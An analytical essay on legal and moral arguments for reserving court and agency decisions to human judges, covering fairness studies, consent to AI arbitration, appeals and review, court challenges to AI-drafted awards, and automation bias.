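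*Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026) makes this case, drawing on Kralik's sixteen years as a judge in Los Angeles, where some judges now use a program called Learned Hand to draft tentative rulings. Kralik concedes that judges make mistakes a machine might not, but argues that they make them in the open. Appeal courts can correct the mistakes, and a state commission can bring charges against the judges. Kralik asks how a litigant would even find a machine's programmers.

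An institution can reply by naming an official who answers for the whole system. For Caputo, accountability requires that outsiders can identify the official or institution responsible for an action, which doesn't require that person to have decided every case. A health minister answers for hospitals without treating patients. This reply works well for faults that affect many people, and less well for a prisoner who wants to know why he is in prison, because the official can defend the system's error rate but never weighed his case.

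Huq points out that states often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. These examples show that governments often fall short of the standard of giving reasons, which is a weak argument for abandoning it. Huq is more sympathetic to reserving decisions about lethal force for humans. He writes that one might plausibly speak of an obligation to keep a human role in drone strikes if doing so reduced their number without seriously harming a war effort.

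### Dignity and being heard

A hearing may also matter for its own sake. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes two influential versions of this idea. For the legal theorist Lon Fuller, adjudication is distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. For the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own perspective on how the law applies to them. The objection to a machine adjudicator is that people have not really had a hearing if it processes their arguments without understanding them.

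Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (the right to be judged by a human) that the European Convention's guarantee of a fair trial already requires a human judge, and that treaties and constitutions should make the requirement explicit. He also quotes Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, who holds that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

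Huq doubts that human judges treat people with more dignity than machines would. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, take a dislike to them and decide the case in minutes. A machine might be less humiliating. Huq also expects the demand for human decision-makers to fade, because what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation.

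These are good objections to the claim that human hearings are always more respectful, but they do not answer the claim that a state may use force against people only if it involves them personally in the decision. Huq admits that he has no complete response to that second claim, though he does not find it convincing. The case for human hearings has also weakened, because a language model can now respond to an argument in detail, for instance by changing a draft when a tenant points to an overlooked receipt. The remaining argument is that an answer from something that could never lose a home is worth less than an answer from someone who could, and no performance test can settle whether that is true.

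### Whether people see machine decisions as fair

Researchers can more easily test whether people feel they have had a fair hearing. For their first experiment, in September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population. Each read one of three stories, in which John Smith is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants.

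| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rated the algorithm as less fair than a human, but an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a human who offered neither. A human who offered both scored highest, so a court that already provides hearings and clear reasons would still be seen as less fair if it switched to an algorithm that provided them too.

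In the second experiment, the researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained about 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained only 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John had a voice explained 2 percent. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions that the researchers could not test. They suggest that people object to machines mainly because they expect worse decisions, even though the stories described both decision-makers as highly accurate. But even if people believed that the two were equally accurate, the researchers estimated that about 0.42 of the 0.59-point gap would remain.

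A newer study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), suggests a much easier way to close the gap. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, the researchers added a third kind of decision-maker, a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. They found that this removed the gap even when the human barely checked the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

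That finding is the clearest reason perceived fairness can't settle the moral question. If a glance from a human satisfies people, their satisfaction is weak evidence that anyone considered the case. The participants were also reading about a stranger, and someone facing prison might judge the procedure differently. Averages can also hide disagreement, and most people's approval does not justify a procedure to the person who loses under it.

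What people find acceptable also changes. When Vos was at school, he and his classmates debated whether speed cameras could ever work, and the prevailing view was that people would never accept them. If acceptance determined what was right, a wrong could become right merely because people got used to it.

Perceived fairness still matters in practice, because people who think a court is fair may be more willing to obey it, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence for this effect. These perceptions don't show which decisions to reserve for humans. In the first experiment, the gap was somewhat larger for sentencing than for the camera refund, but the difference was not statistically significant, so treating prison differently from a refund requires a moral argument.

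### The development of the law

Judges also make law, especially in countries where earlier rulings bind later courts. They do so partly by disagreeing, as different trial judges try different answers to a new situation and appeal courts choose among them. Kralik argues that a single program would end this variety. Vos worries that machines would decide based on what was known at one point in time, and that people might eventually become unable to check or improve on their answers. Crootof (2019) named this kind of danger "technological–legal lock-in" in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*.

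Kralik's example of human invention is Learned Hand, the judge after whom the Los Angeles program is named. In 1947, Hand used an algebraic formula to decide whether a barge owner should have kept a crewman on board. The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do, much as Posner later calculated error costs. Kralik expects that AI will probably be this inventive "someday soon", so the argument for reserving decisions cannot depend on machines being unoriginal. He still worries about whose politics an inventive machine would bring to the law.

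Even if the argument succeeds, it covers few cases. Most disputes about unpaid bills create no new law, and legislatures and appeal courts can develop the law without a human deciding every claim. Huq adds that the benefit goes to the public rather than to the person in court, so it is hard to describe as that person's right. But someone has to notice when an ordinary-looking claim raises a new question. If machines decide all the first cases, appeal judges see only the questions that the losing side recognises and can afford to pursue.

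### Irreversible harm and control of the system

One argument for reserving prison sentences for human judges is that a single fault in a machine can wrongly imprison hundreds of people, and no court can give back the time they serve. Human judges' mistakes are just as irreversible, but they are scattered across cases. When a machine's fault costs people money, the institution can repay everyone affected, which is the machine's main advantage over scattered human error. That advantage is lost once people have served their sentences. If the machine and human judges have equal error rates, the expected number of wrongful sentences is the same, so the argument persuades only those who think one large disaster is worse than the same harm spread over many years.

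Handing decisions to a machine may also be hard to reverse. A court system that stops appointing judges for ten years will have few experienced ones left if it wants to go back.

Control of the system is a stronger reason for concern. A government that wants harsher rulings from a thousand judges has to persuade them, replace them or change the law in public. If one system makes all the rulings, whoever controls it can change how it rules with an update, however accurate it has been. Farooqui reports a similar argument by the legal scholar Marcin Górski, who holds that a machine can't be independent in the way a judge is, because it remains a tool of those who program or train it.

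Human judges also limit how much power a state can use, because there are only so many of them. If a county has ten judges who can each hear 2,000 eviction cases a year, its courts can order at most 20,000 evictions a year, no matter how many landlords apply. Using a machine to decide cases removes that limit. Huq calls the human role a kind of friction and says that its value depends on what it slows down. Delay may protect tenants facing eviction, but it harms people waiting for benefit payments.

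Huq shares the concern about power but doubts that an individual right would help. People under pressure from a government or a large company are poorly placed to invoke their rights, and powerful institutions tend to find ways around them. He would rather break up the concentration of power directly. This is a good objection to a right that each person has to claim, but it is much weaker when an outcome such as imprisonment is reserved for humans, because the machine is then forbidden to order it whether or not the prisoner objects.

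### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Huq tests his view on the difficult case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. The case naturally suggests that everyone should be able to ask for a human.

Huq answers that any system makes some mistakes, and that what matters is whether Taylor faced a badly designed one. A human check might have helped her but made the system worse overall. He cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made its predictions less accurate. He also points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the sentencing guidelines no longer bound them. In some districts, the differences almost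 doubled.

Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its field's usual performance standards. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would add. Taylor could demand that the agency test and repair its system, which would also help the next person with the same problem. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports the idea and describes the aim as better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

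Not all later scholars have agreed with Huq. Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. But they agree with Huq that humans often review an algorithm's output badly, so their argument supports leaving a decision entirely to a human more than it supports adding a human check. Farooqui wants a human to have the final authority in every court case, which would rule out Huq's alternative in court.

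Huq does not want machines to decide everything, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. In 2020 he thought them suitable for high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare claims and bail, but unsuitable for questions with an ethical element. He based that limit on what the technology could do. Language models can now write reasoned answers to ethical questions, so his reason no longer supports the limit. Anyone who wants to keep it has to argue that a machine should not answer such questions even if it can, which is the kind of argument he rejected.

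His case against human review also depends partly on machines being more accurate than people. If the two are equally accurate, having a human decide costs more money but causes no additional errors, so even a modest moral reason could justify it.

### Prison, removal of a child, eviction and a $2,000 invoice

The arguments apply to these four outcomes with very different force:

| Argument | Prison | Removal of a child | Eviction | $2,000 invoice |
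|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finality | Covers the first decision too | Covers the first decision too | Covers the appeal, if the tenant can stay until then | Covers the appeal |
| Discretion and mercy | Strong | Strong | Depends on the law | Weak |
| Answering for force | Strong | Strong | Strong | Applies only if the debtor doesn't pay |
| Being heard | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Development of the law | New questions only | New questions only | New questions only | New questions only |
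| Irreversible harm | Yes | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Concentrated power | Strong | Strong | Strong when there are many cases | Weak |

The case for reserving a decision is strongest for prison sentences. An appeal can't restore the months a person serves while waiting for it, and a government that controlled sentencing software could use it against its opponents. Reserving the decision causes few additional wrongful imprisonments while the machine is only as accurate as a judge, but more if the machine improves. If judges wrongly imprison people in 8 of every 1,000 cases and a machine would do so in 5, reservation puts three more people in prison by mistake for every 1,000 cases. At some point the additional errors become too many to accept, and none of the arguments establishes how many is too many. A court could reduce them by having a second judge review every case in which the machine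 disagrees with the first.

If the decision to remove a child is reserved for a human, the decision to leave a child at home must be reserved too, because a child left with a violent parent may die. The child's greatest need is for the right answer, so Vos goes too far in suggesting that, in cases about children, society's acceptance of the outcome may matter more than whether the court got it right. But where the evidence supports more than one answer, a judge who has met the family and can explain the choice to them has an advantage that accuracy does not capture.

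Whether a court can show mercy in an eviction case depends on the law. If the court must order eviction once the rent is two months late, it has no discretion, and a machine could check the payments. If the court may give the tenant more time, someone has to weigh an illness or a child's exams against the landlord's need for the money. The arguments about force and power apply in both cases, because bailiffs may remove the family and a cheap procedure could lead to many more evictions. These arguments support reserving the eviction order for a human, while a machine calculates the arrears. An appeal is an adequate substitute only if the tenant can stay in the home until a judge has heard it.

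The case for reserving the decision to a human is weakest for the invoice. The loser can recover the money on appeal, the court usually has to establish only whether someone did the work and received payment, and two companies have no human dignity at stake. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) suggests that AI might handle repetitive small claims through digital forms, with an appeal to a human judge as a safeguard. Vos (2026), in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, also thinks people will quite likely come to accept, on economic grounds, machines deciding small disputes at first instance. The argument about force applies only if the debtor refuses to pay, and a court can meet it by requiring a human to authorise the bailiffs.

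## Consent and the right to a human decision afterwards

If two companies agree to let a machine decide their dispute over an invoice, the machine's authority comes from that agreement. Courts and benefits agencies usually have no such agreement. Consent therefore changes what a machine may decide. A right to take the case to a human afterwards may partly make up for a lack of consent.

### Vos's distinction between agreed and imposed decisions

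In his Sydney lecture of August 18, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) saw no reason of principle to stop "competent commercial parties" from agreeing to a procedure like the AAA's. He expects other litigants to choose machines too, once machines prove at least as reliable as judges, because they could get a decision within minutes at little or no cost instead of waiting months or years. He thinks this may start with largely mathematical questions, such as the damages for an injury or the value of a minority shareholder's stake.

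Vos argues that courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who has not given free and fully informed consent. He also regards the right to a human judge in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases as so entrenched that only legislation could change it. Without a new law, a court could not let a machine set the damages in an injury claim, even if both sides wanted it to. In arbitration, he thinks consent alone is enough. He expects disagreement about what the new law should contain, including whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

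Much of the argument depends on the word "competent", which Vos does not define. A self-employed roofer and a national developer are both commercial parties, but only the developer has lawyers who can assess an AI adjudicator.

### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

Vos objects to imposed decisions partly because he thinks an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. He acknowledges that some people disagree. Article 6 also requires the tribunal to be "established by law", and the similar guarantee in Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights adds that it must be "competent".

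Neither treaty explicitly requires a tribunal to be human, but their drafters had no reason to consider anything else. A machine could meet some of the requirements easily. The requirement that a tribunal be "established by law" is no obstacle, because a statute can authorise a system as readily as it can create a court. A machine also owns no shares in the parties and has no personal ties to them. But its decisions can still consistently favour one kind of party, and that bias is harder to discover than a judge's shareholding.

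Independence is the most difficult requirement to meet. The European Court of Human Rights considers how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the body appears independent. An AI adjudicator is not protected from outside pressure if a ministry can change it with an update. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving judges control of the system and forbidding changes to it for a fixed period. The better argument against Vos may then be that the court is still the tribunal and the machine is only its tool. That arrangement would satisfy the independence requirement, but no judge would have considered the parties' arguments.

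Some constitutions are harder to reconcile with AI adjudicators. Australia's requires a jury for trials on indictment for federal offences, and Vos finds it hard to imagine a machine counting as a jury.

People can give up some of their Article 6 rights, as they do when they choose arbitration, but only if they do so freely. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found that a speed skater had not freely accepted an arbitration clause, because refusing it would have meant giving up her profession. The arbitration therefore had to meet the standards of Article 6. If Vos is right about what a tribunal is, an employer could not avoid those standards by naming a machine as the arbitrator in a clause that its staff had to sign.

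### When agreement counts as consent

Standard-form contracts will matter more if AI adjudicators move beyond construction and commercial disputes. Bloomberg Government reported that the AAA expects its tool to reach consumer and employment law eventually. In those fields, one side usually writes the contract and the other can only accept or decline it. A useful test of consent is whether the person could have refused the clause on AI adjudication and kept the rest of the contract. Similarly, under the GDPR, whether consent is free depends partly on whether the contract was conditional on consent to data processing that it did not need.

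Offering a free decision by machine can also put pressure on people to consent. Suppose a court offers a roofer who is owed $12,000 a choice between a free decision by a machine tomorrow and a decision by a judge in two years. The roofer will probably choose the machine, and is better off for having the choice. But the court controls both options. If it cuts judges because machines are taking cases, and the wait grows to three years, the court has created the pressure to consent. A sensible condition is that the human procedure must not become slower or more expensive after the machine is introduced. This matters even more for a benefits agency, because applicants who need money for rent cannot apply anywhere else.

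Requiring both sides to consent protects people who distrust an AI adjudicator, but it also helps debtors who want to delay. The roofer's customer, for example, may prefer to refuse the AI adjudicator and wait two more years for the court. At 8 percent interest, keeping the $12,000 for that time is worth about $2,000, unless the court adds interest to the judgment.

The timing of an agreement to use an AI adjudicator affects how fair it is. Two builders who sign a contract before any dispute arises do not know which of them will later sue, so each has a reason to choose a procedure that treats both sides well. A bank lacks that reason because it knows from the start that it will usually be the claimant against its borrowers. Parties who agree before a dispute may also be accepting an AI system they cannot examine, because the version that will decide their case does not exist yet.

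Once a dispute has arisen, both sides know the sum at stake, the evidence and the current version of the system. Their consent is better informed but harder to obtain, because each side is suspicious of anything that helps the other. For companies of similar strength, agreeing in advance seems good enough, provided they can withdraw if the system changes substantially. Consent from consumers, tenants and employees should count only if they give it after the dispute has arisen.

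### What a party would have to be told

Practitioners have suggested some requirements for informed consent. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), a collection of comments on the AAA's tool, the lawyer Omer Er called for disclosures that parties cannot waive, covering how far the AI is involved and what data it uses. Another contributor, Daniel Guadalupe, thought lawyers would have an ethical duty to understand the technology before their clients consented. He also worried that a system trained on past awards might favour homeowners over contractors.

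A description of the data is of limited use to someone who cannot tell how it affects the results. To make a real choice, a party would need to know:

- what the machine decides, and what a human does before the decision takes effect
- how often the machine is wrong in this type of case, for each side separately, and how often human adjudicators are wrong
- what data the developers used, and whether the version may change before the decision
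- how often the other party has used the system, and with what results
- what the human procedure costs and how long it takes
- who can overturn the decision, on what grounds and by when
- whether courts will enforce it in the place where the loser has money

Parties need a separate error rate for each side because an overall rate can hide a difference between the two. If eight of every ten mistakes in tenancy disputes go against tenants, a tenant is four times as likely as a landlord to lose because of a mistake. The AAA has not published even an overall error rate for its tool, so parties who use it cannot take one into account.

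Frequent users may also know more about the AI Arbitrator than any disclosure contains. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, in the same collection, predict that parties will build "shadow" models that imitate it and use them to test arguments. A developer with a good imitation could consent only in the cases it expected to win, while its opponents consented without a fair idea of the result. An institution could prevent this by requiring frequent users to accept or refuse the AI Arbitrator in advance for a whole class of disputes, while letting their opponents decide case by case.

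### Laws that require a human arbitrator

Parties cannot validly consent to an AI arbitrator where the law allows only humans to arbitrate. Under Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure, only a natural person may act as an arbitrator. A&O Shearman reads Article 10(1) of the United Arab Emirates' 2018 arbitration law as requiring a human too. An award issued by a machine alone would be vulnerable to challenge in either country, even if both parties had agreed to it.

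According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), a French court could annul an award if the arbitrator merely signed what an AI had decided. But the losing party would have to prove this, and an arbitrator's deliberations are normally secret.

A stricter California law, signed on September 30, 2026, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, contains no exception for parties who consent. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, which would be 2027 for this one.

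It is unclear whether this law rules out the AAA's procedure, in which a human can rewrite the draft. Reed Smith (2026), commenting on an earlier version of the bill, thought it would keep the AI Arbitrator out of California-based cases. The bill's history, in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), supports a strict reading. The legislature removed a sentence that made arbitrators responsible for the whole award regardless of any AI tools that assisted with the decision. That sentence had implied that some assistance was acceptable. But the rule about outside information would be pointless if arbitrators could not use AI at all.

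Federal law may override the ban. Before the bill passed, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban risked conflicting with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the Court considers a human decision-maker one of those attributes. If it does, the Act would not protect an agreement to use a machine alone, but otherwise the parties' consent might prevail over California's ban.

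### Enforcement under the New York Convention

When the loser's assets are abroad, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitral awards. Courts may refuse only on limited grounds. Three provisions matter most for AI-drafted awards:

| Provision | Possible objection | Effect of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Article I(2) | Arbitrators did not make the award | Weak on its own; a human who reviews and signs helps more |
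| Article V(1)(d) | The procedure broke the parties' agreement or, if they had none on the point, the law of the place of arbitration | Strong if the agreement clearly covers the machine's role |
| Article V(2)(b) | Enforcement would violate the enforcing country's public policy | Weak, because two parties cannot waive a country's public policy |

Akin Gump thought the AAA's human arbitrator might reduce the risk under Article I(2) but not eliminate it. A&O Shearman warned that a losing party that had consented to the AI might still invoke the law of the place of arbitration under Article V(1)(d). The article's text favours the parties' agreement over that law, but a court in that place could still annul the award under its own law, and courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it.

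Most courts require a substantial defect, or a link between the defect and the result, before they refuse to enforce an award under Article V(1)(d), according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The parties can lower the risk further by choosing a place of arbitration whose law does not require a human arbitrator and by checking the law wherever the loser has assets. That research could easily cost more than a $25,000 claim justifies, so machine-drafted awards are more practical for now when both parties and their assets are in one country.

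### Court challenges over arbitrators' use of AI

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award over AI-generated reasoning, the first reported case of a court doing so. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider's side gave notice of the dispute nearly three years after the authority refused payment, and the contract allowed 90 days. The legal sources cited in his award, including three court decisions and a scholarly article, did not exist.

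The court annulled the award on April 22, 2026. It reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator, here from a list of ten names, may expect that person to decide. Arbitrators may use clerks and research tools, but they must remain responsible for the reasoning. The court also quoted an earlier ruling that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may not discover such a mistake.

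The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, gave Global Arbitration Review a different account, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not verify. If so, he delegated the citations but not the decision. Invented citations can appear whether the arbitrator or the AI decided the case, so they are weak evidence of who did. They are much better evidence that nobody checked the reasoning, which the court could reasonably treat as serious when no real authority supported the award.

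The result may have been right, since the court found that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. The same challenge could have failed in England, where a challenger has to show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity. The Quebec court cared more about whether the parties had received the decision-maker they agreed on, so its ruling is a poor precedent against an award that an AI drafted with both parties' consent.

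In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the American case that ended without a ruling on AI, the consumer's petition cited statements in the award that had no basis in the record, such as a claim that Roblox, a children's gaming platform, had succeeded with horror elements. The petition also alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanted to finish before a trip, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph looked machine-written, and it answered that this was likely, which is poor evidence. Valve pointed out that the petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

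The judge dismissed the petition because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). The same threshold would keep most disputes under a low value cap out of federal court. The losing parties would generally have to go to state court, so states may reach different answers about AI-drafted awards.

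### Appeal in place of consent

In both cases, the court was asked to annul an award, not to hear an appeal. A court hearing such a request does not decide who should have won, and in Quebec even a "legally tenuous" award stands if the procedure was sound. An appeal to a human who can change the result offers much more protection.

A right to appeal to a human can partly replace consent. A party who appeals is refusing the machine's decision, and is better informed than anyone asked in advance because the result is known. For an agency with a million claims, allowing appeals is also more practical than asking every applicant to agree beforehand.

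The European Court of Human Rights accepts a similar arrangement for some bodies. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about the professional discipline of doctors, it held that the first body to decide need not satisfy Article 6 if a court with full power over the case can review the decision. But in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) it held that an ordinary criminal court must satisfy Article 6 from the start. So even if a machine cannot be a tribunal, an agency might let it make first decisions, though a criminal court could not.

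A right of appeal is an imperfect substitute for consent because it treats silence as acceptance. Some people don't appeal because they are satisfied, but others never opened the letter announcing the decision. An appeal also puts the winner through a second procedure, even though they may have been content with the machine's decision.

For individuals, there is a good case for requiring both consent and an appeal. The GDPR does roughly this, since people who explicitly consent to an automated decision can still contest it. Companies often prefer to give up the appeal. Most international commercial parties who arbitrate in London exclude appeals on points of law, according to Mayer Brown, because they value a final answer. It seems reasonable to let them exclude appeals from an AI's decision too, if they have taken advice.

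As a compromise for construction disputes, Smiley and Rogers suggest that an AI-assisted decision on a routine claim could bind the parties provisionally, so that someone gets paid and work continues, while either side keeps the right to full arbitration later. This works if the recipient can repay the money, but not if the recipient may be bankrupt by the time the arbitration ends.

### How many mistakes appeals correct

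Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 percent of them wrong. If 20 percent of the 100 people it wronged appeal, and 90 percent of those appeals succeed, human reviewers correct 18 mistakes. The other 82 remain, so 8.2 percent of all decisions are still wrong. In general:

**Remaining error rate = machine error rate × (1 − appeal rate × success rate)**

The appeal rate here is the share of wronged people who appeal, and the formula assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. Changing one number at a time shows where improvement would help most:

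| Change | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 8.0% |
| 40% of wronged people appeal | 6.4% |
| The machine's error rate falls to 5% | 4.1% |

Perfect reviewers would barely help, because most wronged people never appeal. Doubling the appeal rate would help far more, and halving the machine's error rate would help more still. The example also shows how far successful appeals understate a machine's errors, since 18 reversals in 1,000 decisions would suggest an error rate below 2 percent.

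### Rehearing and review for error

In a rehearing, a human decides the case from the beginning, usually with the power to hear new evidence, and owes the first decision no deference. In a review for error, the human changes the machine's decision only if it contains a specified kind of mistake. Only a rehearing gives the party a human decision on the case itself, because a reviewer may uphold a result they would not have chosen.

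The difference between a review for error and a rehearing matters most when the record is incomplete. Suppose a machine orders a tenant to pay for scraped walls because nobody mentioned that her wheelchair scraped them. A review for error would uphold the decision, since it was correct on the documents available. At a rehearing, she could explain what happened.

Rehearings cost more than reviews. In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose that 20 people who wrongly lost and 45 who rightly lost appeal. Rehearing all 65 cases at $1,500 each costs $97,500 and corrects 18 of the 20 mistakes. If reviews cost $500 each and catch only half of the mistakes, they cost $32,500 and correct 10. Each of the 8 additional corrections therefore costs about $8,100, which is hard to justify on cost alone when a typical claim is worth $2,000. An institution that promises rehearings for small claims has to defend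 them mainly as a substitute for consent.

An adjudication system could limit the expense of human review by having a person check the machine's decision for error when the parties freely agreed to machine adjudication, and rehear the case when they did not. In a rehearing, the person should decide before seeing the machine's answer, since otherwise the second decision may just repeat the first.

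### Fees, deadlines and who appeals

A fee that looks small can make a machine's decision final in practice. Suppose an appeal costs $200 in fees and $150 in lost wages. Someone who knew that her appeal was justified, and that justified appeals succeed 90 percent of the time, would find it worthwhile if more than about $390 were at stake. But people who lose often can't tell whether the machine was wrong. Someone who puts her chances at 50 percent would need more than $700 at stake. Refunding the fee after a successful appeal lowers that to $500.

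A value cap sends small claims to the AI adjudicator, and an appeal fee then deters people with the smallest claims from taking them to a human. An institution that relies on a right of appeal instead of consent should therefore make the first appeal free, at least for individuals. Free appeals may attract losing parties who only want to delay payment. The institution can discourage this by requiring companies to deposit the disputed sum while they appeal, but a tenant or benefit claimant may not have the money for a deposit.

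Deadlines should allow for the difference in speed between machines and people. Vos observed that people may need days or months to understand and accept a conclusion that an AI reached in seconds. Finding a fault can also take time. In the Quebec case, the award came on August 8, 2025, and the two challenges followed on November 5 and 6, near the end of the three months the law allows. The challengers were organisations with lawyers, and invented citations are among the easiest faults to check. A person on her own who must discover that a machine misread her payslip may well need longer.

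Unequal access to appeals can make the whole procedure unfair even when the machine treats landlords and tenants equally. Suppose 50 of the 100 mistakes went against landlords and 50 against tenants. If 35 percent of the wronged landlords appeal but only 5 percent of the wronged tenants do, the overall appeal rate is still 20 percent. After successful appeals, about 34 mistakes against landlords remain, compared with about 48 against tenants.

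Help with appeals would narrow this gap, and so would a decision letter that lets people request a human decision with one click. The institution could also order a rehearing itself whenever an individual loses without having taken part, which would cover the people least likely to respond, such as debtors who ignore their post.

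## Human approval and the referral of doubtful cases

An appeal corrects mistakes only for people who bring one. Human approval covers every case, because the machine's draft has no effect until a person accepts it. How much this protects people depends on how closely that person reviews the case. A judge who reads the file and could rule the other way is making the decision with the machine's help, but signing drafts unread leaves the decision to the machine.

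### When approval is a decision

Vos considers drawing the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in this area, because AI can advise a judge much faster than the judge can check the advice. For example, he says that if a judge is presented with 1,000 decisions, "economic and time pressures will ..." of the machine's recommendations.

He does not say how long the judge has. A month of 160 working hours would allow less than ten minutes per case. If reading a file properly takes 45 minutes, the judge could read about 213 files and would have to approve the other 787 drafts unread. An AAA arbitrator, who has five business days for a draft, is under much less pressure. But an institution usually introduces drafting to save human time, and a review as thorough as a fresh decision would save almost none, so the institution has a reason to keep the review short.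 In the earlier cost example, a review costs $500 and a full human decision $1,500, which leaves the reviewer roughly a third of the time.

Giving reviewers time doesn't help unless they also have the case file. A reviewer who sees only the draft and the machine's summary can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether the summary left out a receipt. Reading the parties' own documents before the draft helps, because the reviewer can then compare the draft with an independent view.

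The reviewer also needs the power to change the result and to ask for missing evidence. An official who can only accept a draft or send the case back to a six-month queue may approve a doubtful decision because the applicant can't wait that long.

Even a reviewer with full powers may have little incentive to disagree. If the institution pays $500 per case, approving a draft in one hour earns $500 an hour, while rewriting it in five hours earns $100 an hour. Many systems could make this worse by accepting approvals with one click but requiring written reasons for changes. Reviewers can also face more blame for overriding a correct draft than for approving a wrong one, because they can attribute the wrong draft to the machine. Paying reviewers by the hour and requiring brief reasons for approvals too would reduce this bias.

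Another solution is to prevent the tool from drafting decisions. Quebec's Superior Court is testing chatbots that support judges' legal research but refuse any request to generate a decision, according to the Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*. This works only if judges don't use another tool instead. Vos notes that commercial research programs such as Harvey and Legora can also answer the ultimate question in a case, and he thinks some judges may well use language models in ways that official guidance doesn't allow.

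### Over-reliance and ignored advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, the researchers Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that this bias can distort decisions that humans formally control. They conclude that the usual legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple.

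Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, which they are mostly unable to, and that they make faulty algorithms look acceptable by promising a human check. The second point has support from the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that even a cursory human check made an algorithm's decision seem as fair as a human's. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

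Research on judges seems to contradict the worry about automation bias. In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi reviewed studies of American risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. They concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and found no sign that judges rely on them too much. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

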